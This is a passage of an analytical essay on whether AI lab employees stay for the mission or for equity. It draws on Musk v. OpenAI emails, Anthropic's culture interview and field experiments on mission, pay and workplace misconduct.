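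An employee with unvested Anthropic shares worth $6.4 million at the March 2025 price would have lost them by leaving. By May 2026, those shares would have been worth about $100 million, as much as one of Meta's famous pay packages. When Meta was recruiting hardest, Anthropic's valuation was rising towards $170 billion. At that valuation, an employee would have needed about $17.6 million of unvested shares for them to be worth $100 million by May 2026.

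Nobody could be sure of this in 2025. Meta's money was much safer, and an employee who turned it down was gambling heavily on a single company. But an employee could take that gamble simply out of confidence in Anthropic's shares, without any devotion to its mission.

### Separating the mission from everything else

The four labs differ in age, growth, products, equity and the freedom they give researchers, as well as in mission, so four retention rates aren't enough to tell how much each of these matters.

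Growth and age partly overlap as explanations for why staff stay at a lab. A young, expanding lab can offer people new responsibilities, and it has few employees who have done the same job for a decade. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left to start a company after nearly 13 years, which is longer than Anthropic has existed. SignalFire itself says that some of the movement from DeepMind is to be expected when a fashionable start-up competes with an older organisation.

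SignalFire also suggests that engineers like working on products they use themselves, and that Claude's popularity with developers may have helped Anthropic recruit. Product success can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had the most famous AI product in 2023 and 2024 and still kept fewer of its hires. Research freedom fits the pattern at DeepMind better than product success does. SignalFire lists autonomy among Anthropic's attractions too, but it relies on what employees say and doesn't measure how free they are.

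Anthropic also selects for people who already share its aims, which should raise both its offer acceptance rate and its retention. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article produced with one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting, says that every candidate has an interview about culture and values, and that the company will turn away excellent applicants who don't care about its mission. Candidates accepted 88% of offers for technical roles and 95% for sales and related roles.

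Applicants can also learn what a company wants to hear. Some candidates for jobs at Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fortune. The founder of one coaching company justified the price by saying that coaching might add $200,000 to a client's salary.

Anthropic's stock market listing is a better test of whether money was keeping people, because staff could start selling their shares on the first day of trading. That day, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich employees would leave. The shares have traded for only two weeks, which is far too short a time to tell whether they will.

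Researchers could compare monthly departures from Anthropic before and after each date on which staff may sell more shares. OpenAI could serve as a comparison group, since it does not plan to list until 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). In an invented example, monthly departures rise from 0.6% to 1.2% of staff at Anthropic and from 1.5% to 1.7% at OpenAI. Subtracting OpenAI's increase leaves a rise of 0.4 percentage points that the listing might explain. The real comparison would be harder to interpret because OpenAI bought back shares from its staff in August, so some of them already have cash, and its stalled revenue may also drive people away.

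A rise in departures would suggest that locked-up shares had been keeping some people at Anthropic. If departures don't rise, that will be harder to interpret at first, because staff still can't sell most of their shares and would lose any unvested ones by leaving. The most useful evidence will come from people who stay after selling a lot of their shares and have little left to vest, though even they might stay because they enjoy the research.

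Funding rounds could provide a cleaner comparison. If a lab sets the size of a grant in dollars and then converts it into shares at the latest valuation, an engineer who joins just before the valuation triples gets three times as many shares as one who joins just after. Both hear the same vision and do the same sort of work. Equity is the likely reason if the earlier group stays much longer, but it probably matters less than most people assume if both groups stay equally long. SignalFire or Zeki could make this comparison now using start dates from public profiles, although the groups at any one lab would be small.

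## What leaders and staff say about joining and staying

Career data show where people went but not why. Leaders and staff have given their reasons in emails, memos, court testimony, podcasts and interviews. They had the least reason to polish writing they never expected the public to read, and a lawsuit has released a good deal of it. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its non-profit purpose. Both sides published early emails, and their lawyers showed a jury more in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

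### Recruiting for a non-profit

According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman first emailed Musk about a new lab in May 2015. He proposed that the technology should belong to the world through a non-profit, while the researchers would get "startup-like compensation if it works". That November, Brockman wrote that the launch announcement mainly had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk suggested one version for the general public and a longer one for recruits. On 8 December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

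In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, but wrote that the founders believed in the goal and the structure and hoped these were "what matters most to the best in the field". The published announcement kept that hope but replaced the admission about low pay with a statement that the work was difficult.

On OpenAI's launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. He told Musk he thought the staff were all motivated by the mission, but that he wanted to raise their pay to show that OpenAI would look after them. The next day OpenAI raised each founding salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked staff to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

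In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk some figures on what rivals were paying or offering.

| Researcher | Yearly pay or offer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 offered by DeepMind |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million offered by Facebook, verbally |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in vesting stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google |
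| OpenAI's founding staff | $275,000, plus shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran |
| OpenAI's new recruits | $175,000, plus a target bonus of $125,000 |

The founders gave up anywhere from a lot of money to none. Tulloch was close to saying yes but worried about the pay cut. Under the joining condition, he would have had to value his effect on the mission at about $500,000 a year. Nine years later, he first refused and then accepted an offer from Meta. Goodfellow said money wasn't his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the San Francisco area. He joined, but by January 2018 Brockman listed him as working at Google.

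Brockman asked whether to hold firm on pay and hire only people excited enough to accept a pay cut. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. Musk thereby gave up a test of recruits' commitment, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts employers will do when they compete for the same people.

Early decisions to join OpenAI are better evidence of belief than any refusal of Meta's money in 2025, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares of its own to grant. Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google to join, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Calcalist reported that he testified his OpenAI holdings are now worth about $7 billion, but he could hardly have counted on that in 2015.

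### Openness and the moral high ground

In January 2016 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. In an email that Musk answered with "Yup", Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

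OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in its first public answer to Musk's lawsuit, but stopped just before the words about recruitment. VentureBeat noticed that the copy of the email OpenAI posted included those words. A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists the email as a defence exhibit, so OpenAI's side evidently thought Musk's agreement helped its case more than the remark about recruitment hurt it.

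Sutskever's email is strong evidence that he saw openness as a way to attract researchers, who build their careers on published work. But it doesn't show that openness was a pretence. Two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might eventually withhold dangerous technology, so the founders were prepared to admit publicly that openness might end. Still, a researcher who joined in 2016 because OpenAI shared its work would not have known that one of the founders valued sharing partly as a way to recruit.

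Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. He thought that to keep it, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety and be seen to serve other researchers. According to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI* (2026), Musk used the same phrase at the trial and said non-profit status had given OpenAI "a halo effect".

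In the same email, Brockman said OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. If he was right, staff stayed for the mission until a rival offered them enough money. But he had a reason to emphasize pay, since he was asking for help raising much more money. A year later OpenAI created its for-profit arm, partly to attract talent.

Musk recruited OpenAI's researchers while he was its co-chair. In June 2017 he hired Andrej Karpathy for Tesla, his car company, and wrote that OpenAI's leaders would "want to kill me, but it had to be done". That October he told a co-founder of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he could hire directly from OpenAI. Both emails appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk had decided that OpenAI could not compete with Google, so he may have thought he was serving the same cause in another way. But Karpathy's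 move shows that a founding member of a lab with a grand mission would leave it for a car company.

### What the founders admitted about money

In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit version of OpenAI that he would initially control, Sutskever and Brockman emailed him and Altman to say they had made a mistake. They feared that Musk could end up with absolute power over AGI. They said they had not objected earlier because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and they had thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They had also been afraid of damaging the relationship.

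The two men who wrote this believed in the mission, were near the top of the organisation and did not yet own the shares. But they said the prospect of equity had kept them quiet about what they considered a danger to the world. People rarely invent such confessions, though this one also helped them reopen a deal they no longer liked. An engineer with a large unvested grant and much less influence has at least as much reason to stay silent.

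Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman's private notes from the same month include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers used the notes as evidence of greed. Brockman now holds OpenAI shares worth about $30 billion. Four months after writing that note, he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He could easily have wanted both a safe AI and a billion dollars.

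Altman and Musk also talked in private much as they did in public, which is some evidence that they meant what they said. In a text exchange published by Internal Tech Emails, Musk justified his attacks on OpenAI by saying that the fate of civilisation was at stake, and Altman agreed. In the same exchange, Altman assured Musk that OpenAI was recruiting very little from Tesla.

Lawyers on each side chose these documents to help win their case, and some have passages blacked out. Most of the early emails are addressed to Musk, whose money the others needed, so the others had a reason to sound devoted to the cause. The admissions about pay, recruitment and equity are more believable than the declarations of principle because such admissions did less to impress him.

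### Missionaries, mercenaries and stock

In the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring OpenAI's researchers, Altman told his staff on Slack that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He said that OpenAI cared about building AGI well, while other companies treated it as a means to something else. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*, he also promised to review pay across the whole research organisation, "not just for people who Meta happened to target". He added that he saw far more upside in OpenAI's stock than in Meta's.

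Gizmodo called the pay review a stunning admission that the mission was no longer enough. The emails from 2015 show that OpenAI had never relied on the mission alone, since Altman had also responded to DeepMind's counteroffers with an appeal to principle and a pay rise. By the time of the review, he could also point to OpenAI's stock as a financial reason to commit to the mission, so staff who stayed could have done so for the mission, the money or both.

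The two labs also make it harder to leave. Former colleagues see a researcher who accepts Meta's offer as a mercenary, whatever the reason for going. Altman added that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and had gone "quite far down their list". Outsiders can't check this claim, because a leader can always decide after someone leaves that they weren't among the best.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a similar explanation for why his staff stayed. He said in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that everyone it approached had declined. He attributed this to their belief in OpenAI's direction and in its chances of reaching AGI first. He had not heard anyone, even those with offers from Meta, say that Meta would get there first. An investor might hold OpenAI's shares for the same reason, so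 his explanation reveals little about whether people stayed for the mission or the money. Chen also said that Zuckerberg had personally delivered homemade soup to researchers and that Chen now brought soup to people he wanted to hire, so both companies apparently thought that recruiting took more than pay and purpose.

Ben Mann of Anthropic said in July 2025 that the best his colleagues with offers from Meta could do there was make money, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission", and that this could not be bought. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level, doesn't negotiate over it and refused to match individual offers from Meta. Amodei thought this had united the company.

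A policy of equal treatment probably helps morale, since nobody has to wonder whether a colleague got ten times as much for threatening to leave. But Anthropic could also afford the policy while its shares were rising fast.

All these leaders benefit if people believe them, because a reputation for loyal staff reassures investors, discourages rival recruiters and attracts applicants who want to work with believers. The leaders may still be right, and they talk to staff far more than any outsider does, but employees who stay for their shares are unlikely to tell the chief executive that.

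### Interviewing for belief

Low pay screens out some people who don't care about the mission, because they go elsewhere. A lab that pays as well as its rivals needs another way to learn what applicants want. Anthropic relies on its culture interview, which employees nominated for the task conduct. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the interview includes a question about putting the mission above the future share price. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions and not a full script.

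Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says the company has held culture interviews since it began. Two former employees told Axios that this question was added later, and anonymous posts on Blind, a website where staff discuss their employers, place it in 2025, when the shares also became valuable enough for the question to matter. Axios's source said Dario Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

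One person wrote on Blind that they had answered honestly in an interview, saying they would not be happy if the stock went to zero and wanted to do good while building a business that could last. The interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. If that account is accurate, the question may favour people who are willing to say what the company wants to hear, whether or not they mean it.

An example with invented numbers shows how coaching could lower the share of recruits who are committed to the mission. Suppose half of 100 applicants are committed, and 90% of them pass. If only 20% of the others pass, the company hires 45 committed people and 10 others, so 82% of its recruits are committed. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 60%, the company hires 30 of them, and the committed share falls to 60%. Candidates already pay for coaching, and anyone has been able to read the question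 in the news since August.

The interview might also put off people who find the question absurd, and the rest learn from it that the company may one day make a decision that costs them a fortune. Employees could later bring up the interview if a manager rejects a safety proposal because it would hurt the share price.

Critics found Amodei's reported worry funny. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* collected replies such as "Breaking: people work for money". The engineer Gergely Orosz pointed out that Anthropic was an odd company to complain, since it reportedly pays more than any other lab. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives an advertised base salary of $320,000 to $405,000 for Anthropic's staff software engineers, whose shares could be worth far more.

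The worry about applicants' motives makes sense, even if the criticism is fair as a joke. The better a company pays, the more applicants it gets who would work anywhere for that money, so the highest-paying lab has the most reason to ask about motives. Anthropic could reduce the problem by paying less, but it would then lose committed people who have families and mortgages. Amodei and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which is a costlier sign of commitment than an interview answer, though the rest will still leave them extremely rich.

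### Deep believers

Some applicants believe AI will be transformative long before a lab interviews them. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral conviction with claims to knowledge. Members then spread into companies, universities and policy organisations. On this account, many people form this belief in the community before labs hire them. The study doesn't count how many lab employees came from the community, and the labs have since hired thousands of people, many of whom may never have visited its forums.

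Lab researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described the same selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics.

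In interviews about whether AI could take over AI research, lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants suggested two reasons for this gap besides selection. A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched progress for years and seen sceptical arguments repeatedly turn out to be false. More sceptical participants said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors and not to scientific reviewers. The founder of a start-up said that labs needed to raise another $20 billion every year and had to manage investors' expectations.

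AI's progress since those interviews supports the former lab researcher's explanation. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but within about a year AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Labs still have an incentive to exaggerate, but staff who see unreleased results early have good reason to believe in rapid progress, so widespread belief among them need not mean that the lab talked them into it.

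The study doesn't show how common these views are. Only 14% of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions about AI automating research were probably keener to talk. Ten participants came through contacts that included an AI safety training programme. Field and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the participants' employers, but not xAI, and they don't compare the labs.

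### Accounts from inside the labs

One lab employee in the study said that leaders were aware of the worries about runaway AI progress, raised them unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that leadership supported such discussions, whereas academics feared losing funding if they brought the subject up. These accounts count against the idea that labs keep staff by hiding the dangers. But it is much easier to discuss a danger in general than to tell a manager that next month's release should be delayed.

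An OpenAI employee testified at the trial that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning the safety of Musk's plan for AGI. He works for the company Musk was suing, so he was not a neutral witness. Still, his account suggests that founders who warn about AI in public don't always welcome the same warning from staff.

Accounts from Google DeepMind and Meta are less flattering. The former DeepMind engineer, for example, complained about having to build products for Google. At Meta, Tijmen Blankevoort, a departing researcher, told colleagues in July 2025 that hardly anyone in the company's AI division believed in its mission and that most people weren't sure what the mission was. He said he had never met anyone there who truly enjoyed the work.

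If Blankevoort was right, people stayed at Meta for the money and out of habit while the company prepared to offer outsiders far more money. He wrote as he was leaving, when people tend to dwell on what went wrong, but he also risked less by being frank than the colleagues who stayed.

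## Experiments on mission, pay and misconduct in other workplaces

Altman and Amodei say their staff stay because they believe in the mission, but most staff also own shares. Researchers can separate the two motives in an experiment by telling a random group of workers about an employer's purpose and offering everyone the same pay. Nobody has done this with an AI lab's vision. The closest experiments involve online freelancers, students and health workers. Many test the effects of corporate social responsibility, a company's voluntary efforts to benefit society, such as giving to charity.

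### Recruiting with a social purpose

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a company and advertised real data-entry jobs. They varied the wage and whether they told job seekers about the company's social purpose. Mentioning the purpose brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% rise in wages would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately. Purpose and pay worked better together than separately, which helps AI labs that offer both high pay and a mission.

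*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) measured how much pay people would give up. The first of its two experiments used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The 434 American workers in the final sample marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for a one-minute job. A computer then drew a payment at random, and only people who had agreed to that amount could do the job. Workers therefore risked losing the job if they asked for too much, or doing it for less than they thought it was worth if they asked for too little.

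Most of the workers had first read that the company gave to charity. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 12% less than the 15.8 cents asked by those who had read nothing about charity. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so a gap this large could appear by chance up to one time in ten even if the charity message had no effect.

The effect was much larger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than others, and the message removed nearly all of that premium. A similar effect at an AI lab would let it hire the best people at ordinary pay. However, the group that saw no message included only about 23 workers with perfect ratings, a small sample for such a large effect.

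In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, and the others bid $131. Burbano's summary highlights this 44% discount, but the true discount is probably well below that. There were only 79 bids, and a few very high ones widened the gap. The gap shrank to $33 after Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between applicants. The message also promised customers excellent service, and the applicants who read it were more likely to live in Asia.

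Burbano also asked the Mechanical Turk workers how they interpreted the charity message. Those who took it as a sign that the company treats its workers well asked for less money. Whether the message made them feel good about working there had little connection to how much they asked for. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a mission can attract people who don't share it, because they expect a charitable employer to treat them fairly. A self-interested engineer could prefer an AI lab with a noble mission for the same reason.

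People's willingness to give up pay also has limits. *When Too Good Is Too Much* (2020) describes an experiment in which 944 online workers could earn a bonus, part of which went to a cause. Donating a small or moderate share of the bonus did not change how many people took the job, and it made them more productive. When a larger share was donated, fewer people took the job and they got less done.

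Workers also care why an employer does good. Cassar and Meier (2017) reported in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* that charitable incentives can give workers a bad impression of the employer's intentions. A researcher who had joined OpenAI for its openness might have formed a similar impression from Sutskever's email about sharing science to help recruitment.

### Working harder for a cause

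Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that people who believe in a mission will work harder. Carpenter and Gong tested this in *Motivating Agents* (2013) with an experiment during the 2012 American presidential election. They asked students which party they supported, then randomly assigned 207 of them to address letters and stuff envelopes for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Random assignment made this a better test than comparing committed and indifferent employees, who chose their jobs. The letters were meant for independent voters in Ohio, so the work could help a candidate.

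Everyone got $20 for 15 minutes of work. Some also got 50 cents or $1 for each finished letter.

| | Average letters, flat pay | Average letters, with pay per letter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Working for the opponent | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

Students working for their own candidate finished 72% more letters than students assigned to the opponent. Much of this gap came from students who refused to help the opponent. Depending on how they were paid, between a quarter and just under half of those assigned to the opponent produced no letters, compared with only one student assigned to their preferred candidate. Among students who did some work, the gap was 19%. Compared with students who had no strong preference, those working for their own candidate produced about a quarter more letters, and those working for the opponent produced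 43% fewer. A lab may therefore gain more by avoiding people who oppose its work than by hiring believers.

The results only partly fit Besley and Ghatak's model, in which the same bonus adds the same amount of effort for everyone. In the experiment, pay per letter added more than five letters for students working for the opponent but about two for the others. Perhaps the committed students were already writing nearly as fast as they could. In the published version, Carpenter and Gong (2016) also found that performance pay mostly affected mismatched workers.

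Carpenter and Gong also measured how strongly students felt by letting them divide $100 between themselves and a campaign. Students who donated worked less hard for the opponent but no harder for their own candidate. If the same is true at a lab, a grander vision won't get much more work out of people who already believe in it.

Later experiments didn't always find that people work harder for a mission that matches their preferences. In *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, having a mission increased effort, but people worked just as hard for a randomly assigned mission as for a matched one. A second experiment with people selected for their motivation also found no difference. The results may differ because working for a second-choice charity is much less unpleasant than helping a politician one opposes.

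The same experiments let some participants act as employers and set the pay. Employers who didn't care about the mission took advantage of workers who did by paying them less per unit of work. Those who cared a lot paid more, to raise more for the cause. In *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, Gerhards (2013) found that, at every rate of pay, staff of a humanitarian non-profit chose more effort for a mission they supported. According to Carpenter and Gong, the participants who played the employers didn't realise they could have paid these workers less. High pay at a lab is therefore weak evidence that its mission doesn't motivate people.

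People may believe in a mission without thinking that their own work will make much difference. *Political Activists Are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives* reports two field experiments that gave party activists reasons to expect that canvassing would persuade voters or help their careers. Neither reason changed how much they planned to canvass or how much they did. The activists seem to have canvassed because they valued expressing their views, which resembles Besley and Ghatak's "warm glow". If lab staff are like these activists, a lab's mission need not become less appealing as the lab grows. But activists are volunteers who give up some evenings, and someone choosing between two careers probably thinks harder about results.

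### Career rewards in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) studied a worry like Amodei's about recruits' motives. The government of Zambia was creating a new kind of community health worker, and the recruitment material emphasised career prospects in some areas and service to the community in others. The job was the same everywhere, so any later difference in performance came from who had applied and been chosen.

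Emphasising careers attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented. The applicants good enough to be hired were more talented than those in the other areas and cared just as much. In their 2015 draft, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, Ashraf and colleagues reported that the people recruited with career benefits visited 29% more households and held twice as many community meetings. More mothers gave birth in health facilities, and child malnutrition fell by 25%. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014) found in an earlier draft that these recruits were also just as likely to still be in the job after 18 months.

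This experiment is the best evidence against the idea that ambitious people serve a mission badly. It studied a national programme, measured health outcomes, and followed the workers for much longer than 15 minutes. In its summary, the American Economic Association also stresses that applicants' other job options matter. Talented people usually have better alternatives, so an employer that offers only the satisfaction of helping may never receive their applications.

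The result depends on how applicants are selected, though. The career message attracted less caring applicants, but in Zambia choosing for talent happened to remove them. A lab that chooses mainly for talent can't count on the same outcome, because its rewards are much larger. The prospect of a government career might attract an ambitious nurse, whereas $10 million in shares can attract almost any excellent engineer.

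A health worker's performance is also easier to judge than an engineer's. Managers can count household visits, but they can't easily tell when an engineer should have objected to a release and didn't. If Anthropic hired people who were equally productive but cared less about safety, ordinary performance reviews might not reveal it for years.

### Cheating an employer that does good

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni found that telling workers about a company's good works made them more likely to shirk. They hired more than 1,500 workers and gave some of them this message. The share who shirked their main duties was 24% higher in that group. For example, if 20 in every 100 workers would have shirked anyway, the message would have raised the number to about 25.

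List and Momeni explain this by moral licensing, the idea that people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. According to a summary of the research by Chicago Booth, a business school, workers who knew their job led to donations to UNICEF thought better of themselves and felt entitled to cheat. In another experiment, List and Momeni cut two groups' wages and spent more on good works. More workers cheated in both groups, but people may also cheat because of low pay.

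The size of the effect has changed between versions of the paper. In an experiment with over 3,000 people, the 2017 draft reported that 20% more workers shirked. Burbano and Chiles (2018) point out in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* that the draft's main results were statistically significant only when workers read that the company was donating "on behalf of all workers" who helped with the project.

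Burbano and Chiles found the opposite in their own experiment. They hired Mechanical Turk workers to make market research calls and paid a bonus for each completed survey. Each worker had to leave five voicemails. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned all the phone numbers and could compare the calls reported with the calls made. Workers who had read about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, and signing a promise to be honest reduced misreported calls by 0.54. Neither affected false claims for bonuses.

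In a separate survey by Burbano and Chiles, about 200 full-time American employees said how they would behave in a similar job. An employer's good works reduced their stated willingness to lie only if they believed the employer was sincere. Employees who believed this said they would feel worse about lying to the company. On this account, a mission makes cheating more uncomfortable, but only if staff believe it is sincere.

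Burbano and Chiles did find one sign of moral licensing. Callers who said they volunteered for charities were more likely to misreport their calls. This result and the wording of List and Momeni's message suggest that the danger comes from people's pride in their own good deeds, and that admiring their employer's may be harmless. Lab staff have unusual grounds for that pride, because leaders tell them that their own work may save lives or protect humanity.

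Moral licensing itself is disputed. In 2014, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues tried three times to reproduce a well-known moral licensing effect and failed each time. Two workplace experiments also found opposite effects. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a lab's mission makes its staff less honest.

An employer can also undermine its own message by monitoring its staff. In *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2021) found that telling workers about a company's values strengthened their sense of sharing those values, but only when the company wasn't also monitoring them. The threat of monitoring made workers feel that the employer didn't trust them. Labs have good reasons to monitor staff, since one stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, but monitoring may weaken the loyalty that their mission inspires.

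### Acting wrongly on the employer's behalf

A more serious worry than shirking is that a lab's staff might do something wrong to help the lab, such as leaving a bad test result out of a report. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, call this unethical pro-organizational behaviour. They expected it to be more common among people who identify with their employer, treating its successes and failures as their own.

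In two studies of working people, Umphress and colleagues found that employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more likely to act unethically on its behalf if they also believed that one should return favours. A lab that has made an engineer rich has done that engineer a large favour, so equity could influence the engineer's conduct through gratitude as well as through fear of losing it.

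In *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, Umphress and Bingham (2011) suggest that employees who act unethically to help their employer may overlook the moral side of what they are doing, a process they call neutralization. An engineer who softens a safety report might think of it as protecting a careful lab from a careless rival. That excuse would be unusually easy to accept for someone who believed human survival was at stake.

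These studies are surveys, so they can't show that identifying with an employer causes misconduct. People who are willing to bend rules for a company may be more inclined to say they feel part of it. *Doing Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a later study of professional workers, casts doubt on the link between identification and misconduct. Misconduct on the employer's behalf was more common among people who set aside their usual moral standards, and people who saw being moral as an important part of who they are were less likely to set those standards aside. Professionals resemble lab staff more than most survey participants do. The study offers some reassurance about labs that attract conscientious people, provided those people keep applying their standards to the lab itself.

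In BYU Marriott's *Why Employees Do Bad Things for Companies They Love*, Bingham names Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud, as an example of a "high-mission, strong-values organization". Enron advertised its values, but that doesn't show that its staff believed in them or that belief led to the fraud. Many of those involved also made a lot of money from the share price.

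### Asking more of passionate workers

A mission can also change what other people think it is fair to ask of an employee. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies and a meta-analysis of their results. People thought it more acceptable to make workers do unpaid overtime, give up a weekend with their family or take on demeaning tasks outside their job if those workers were passionate about their work. They reasoned that a passionate worker would probably have volunteered and that the work was its own reward.

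Kim and colleagues measured opinions about workers, not how managers treat them. But other experiments suggest that workers do accept greater demands from an employer with a cause. Burbano's *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* found that online workers were more willing to do extra work after reading about their employer's charitable giving. In *The Persistence of Prosocial Work Effort as a Function of Mission Match*, people who identified with an organisation's mission kept working for longer when the organisation expected an unreasonable amount of them. Identifying with that mission mattered more than a general willingness to make sacrifices.

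It would be odd to call someone with $10 million in shares exploited in the ordinary sense. The risk at a lab is more that exhausted people make mistakes, or that managers assume employees who believe in the mission would have agreed to a rushed release anyway, and so will put up with one.

### How far the results apply to AI labs

The percentages can't simply be applied to AI lab pay, because the amounts of money are so different. A 12% discount on a 16-cent task is 2 cents, while on a $3 million pay package it would be $360,000. People may be more willing to give up a few cents than a large sum. But someone who is already rich may find it easier to give up $360,000 than a freelancer finds it to give up $50.

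None of these workers held equity, so hopes about share value could not skew the results, as they can in any data from the labs. But this also means the experiments don't measure how a vision affects what recruits think their shares will be worth.

The missions in these experiments also differ from those of AI labs. Burbano distinguishes purpose in the work itself from purpose in the surrounding company, and the charity messages tested only the second. A safety researcher at Anthropic works directly on the problem that the company says it exists to solve, so the mission could affect them more than a donation to the Red Cross affected people labelling pictures. The charity experiments may be a closer match for someone selling software subscriptions at the same company.

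Most of the experiments also compared a message about purpose with no message at all. A researcher with offers from OpenAI and Anthropic hears two grand visions, and their effects may largely cancel out. The experiments are therefore much more useful for explaining why a talented person might choose either lab over a bank than why they would choose one lab over the other.

The finding that a social purpose attracts applicants is the most likely to apply to AI labs, since it fits both the theory and the labs' own behaviour. The Zambian result probably applies in part, and gives some reason to doubt that high rewards must drive out commitment. The evidence on misconduct is too contradictory to predict whether a vision makes lab staff more or less honest.

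None of these experiments measured whether workers would tell an employer that it was making a dangerous mistake. Researchers could study this fairly cheaply by hiring software engineers for a few weeks, giving some a mission and some a bonus for an early launch, and planting a serious fault in the product. Counting how many engineers reported the fault would test the speaking condition more directly than the experiments with envelopes or voicemails did.

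## Company decisions that show how much risk labs accept

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have had to choose between a precaution and something else they wanted, and several of their decisions are public. Nobody has tested lab leaders on such choices in an experiment. If a vision of transformative AI makes a lab more tolerant of risk, we would expect the lab to drop safety measures when they conflict with its other goals, and its leaders to cite the vision as their reason.

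### The case for staying at the frontier

Both companies have long argued that others will build powerful AI regardless, so a careful lab should build it too and stay among the leaders. In his first email to Musk about a new lab, in 2015, Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the leading edge of AI to influence AGI's effect on society.

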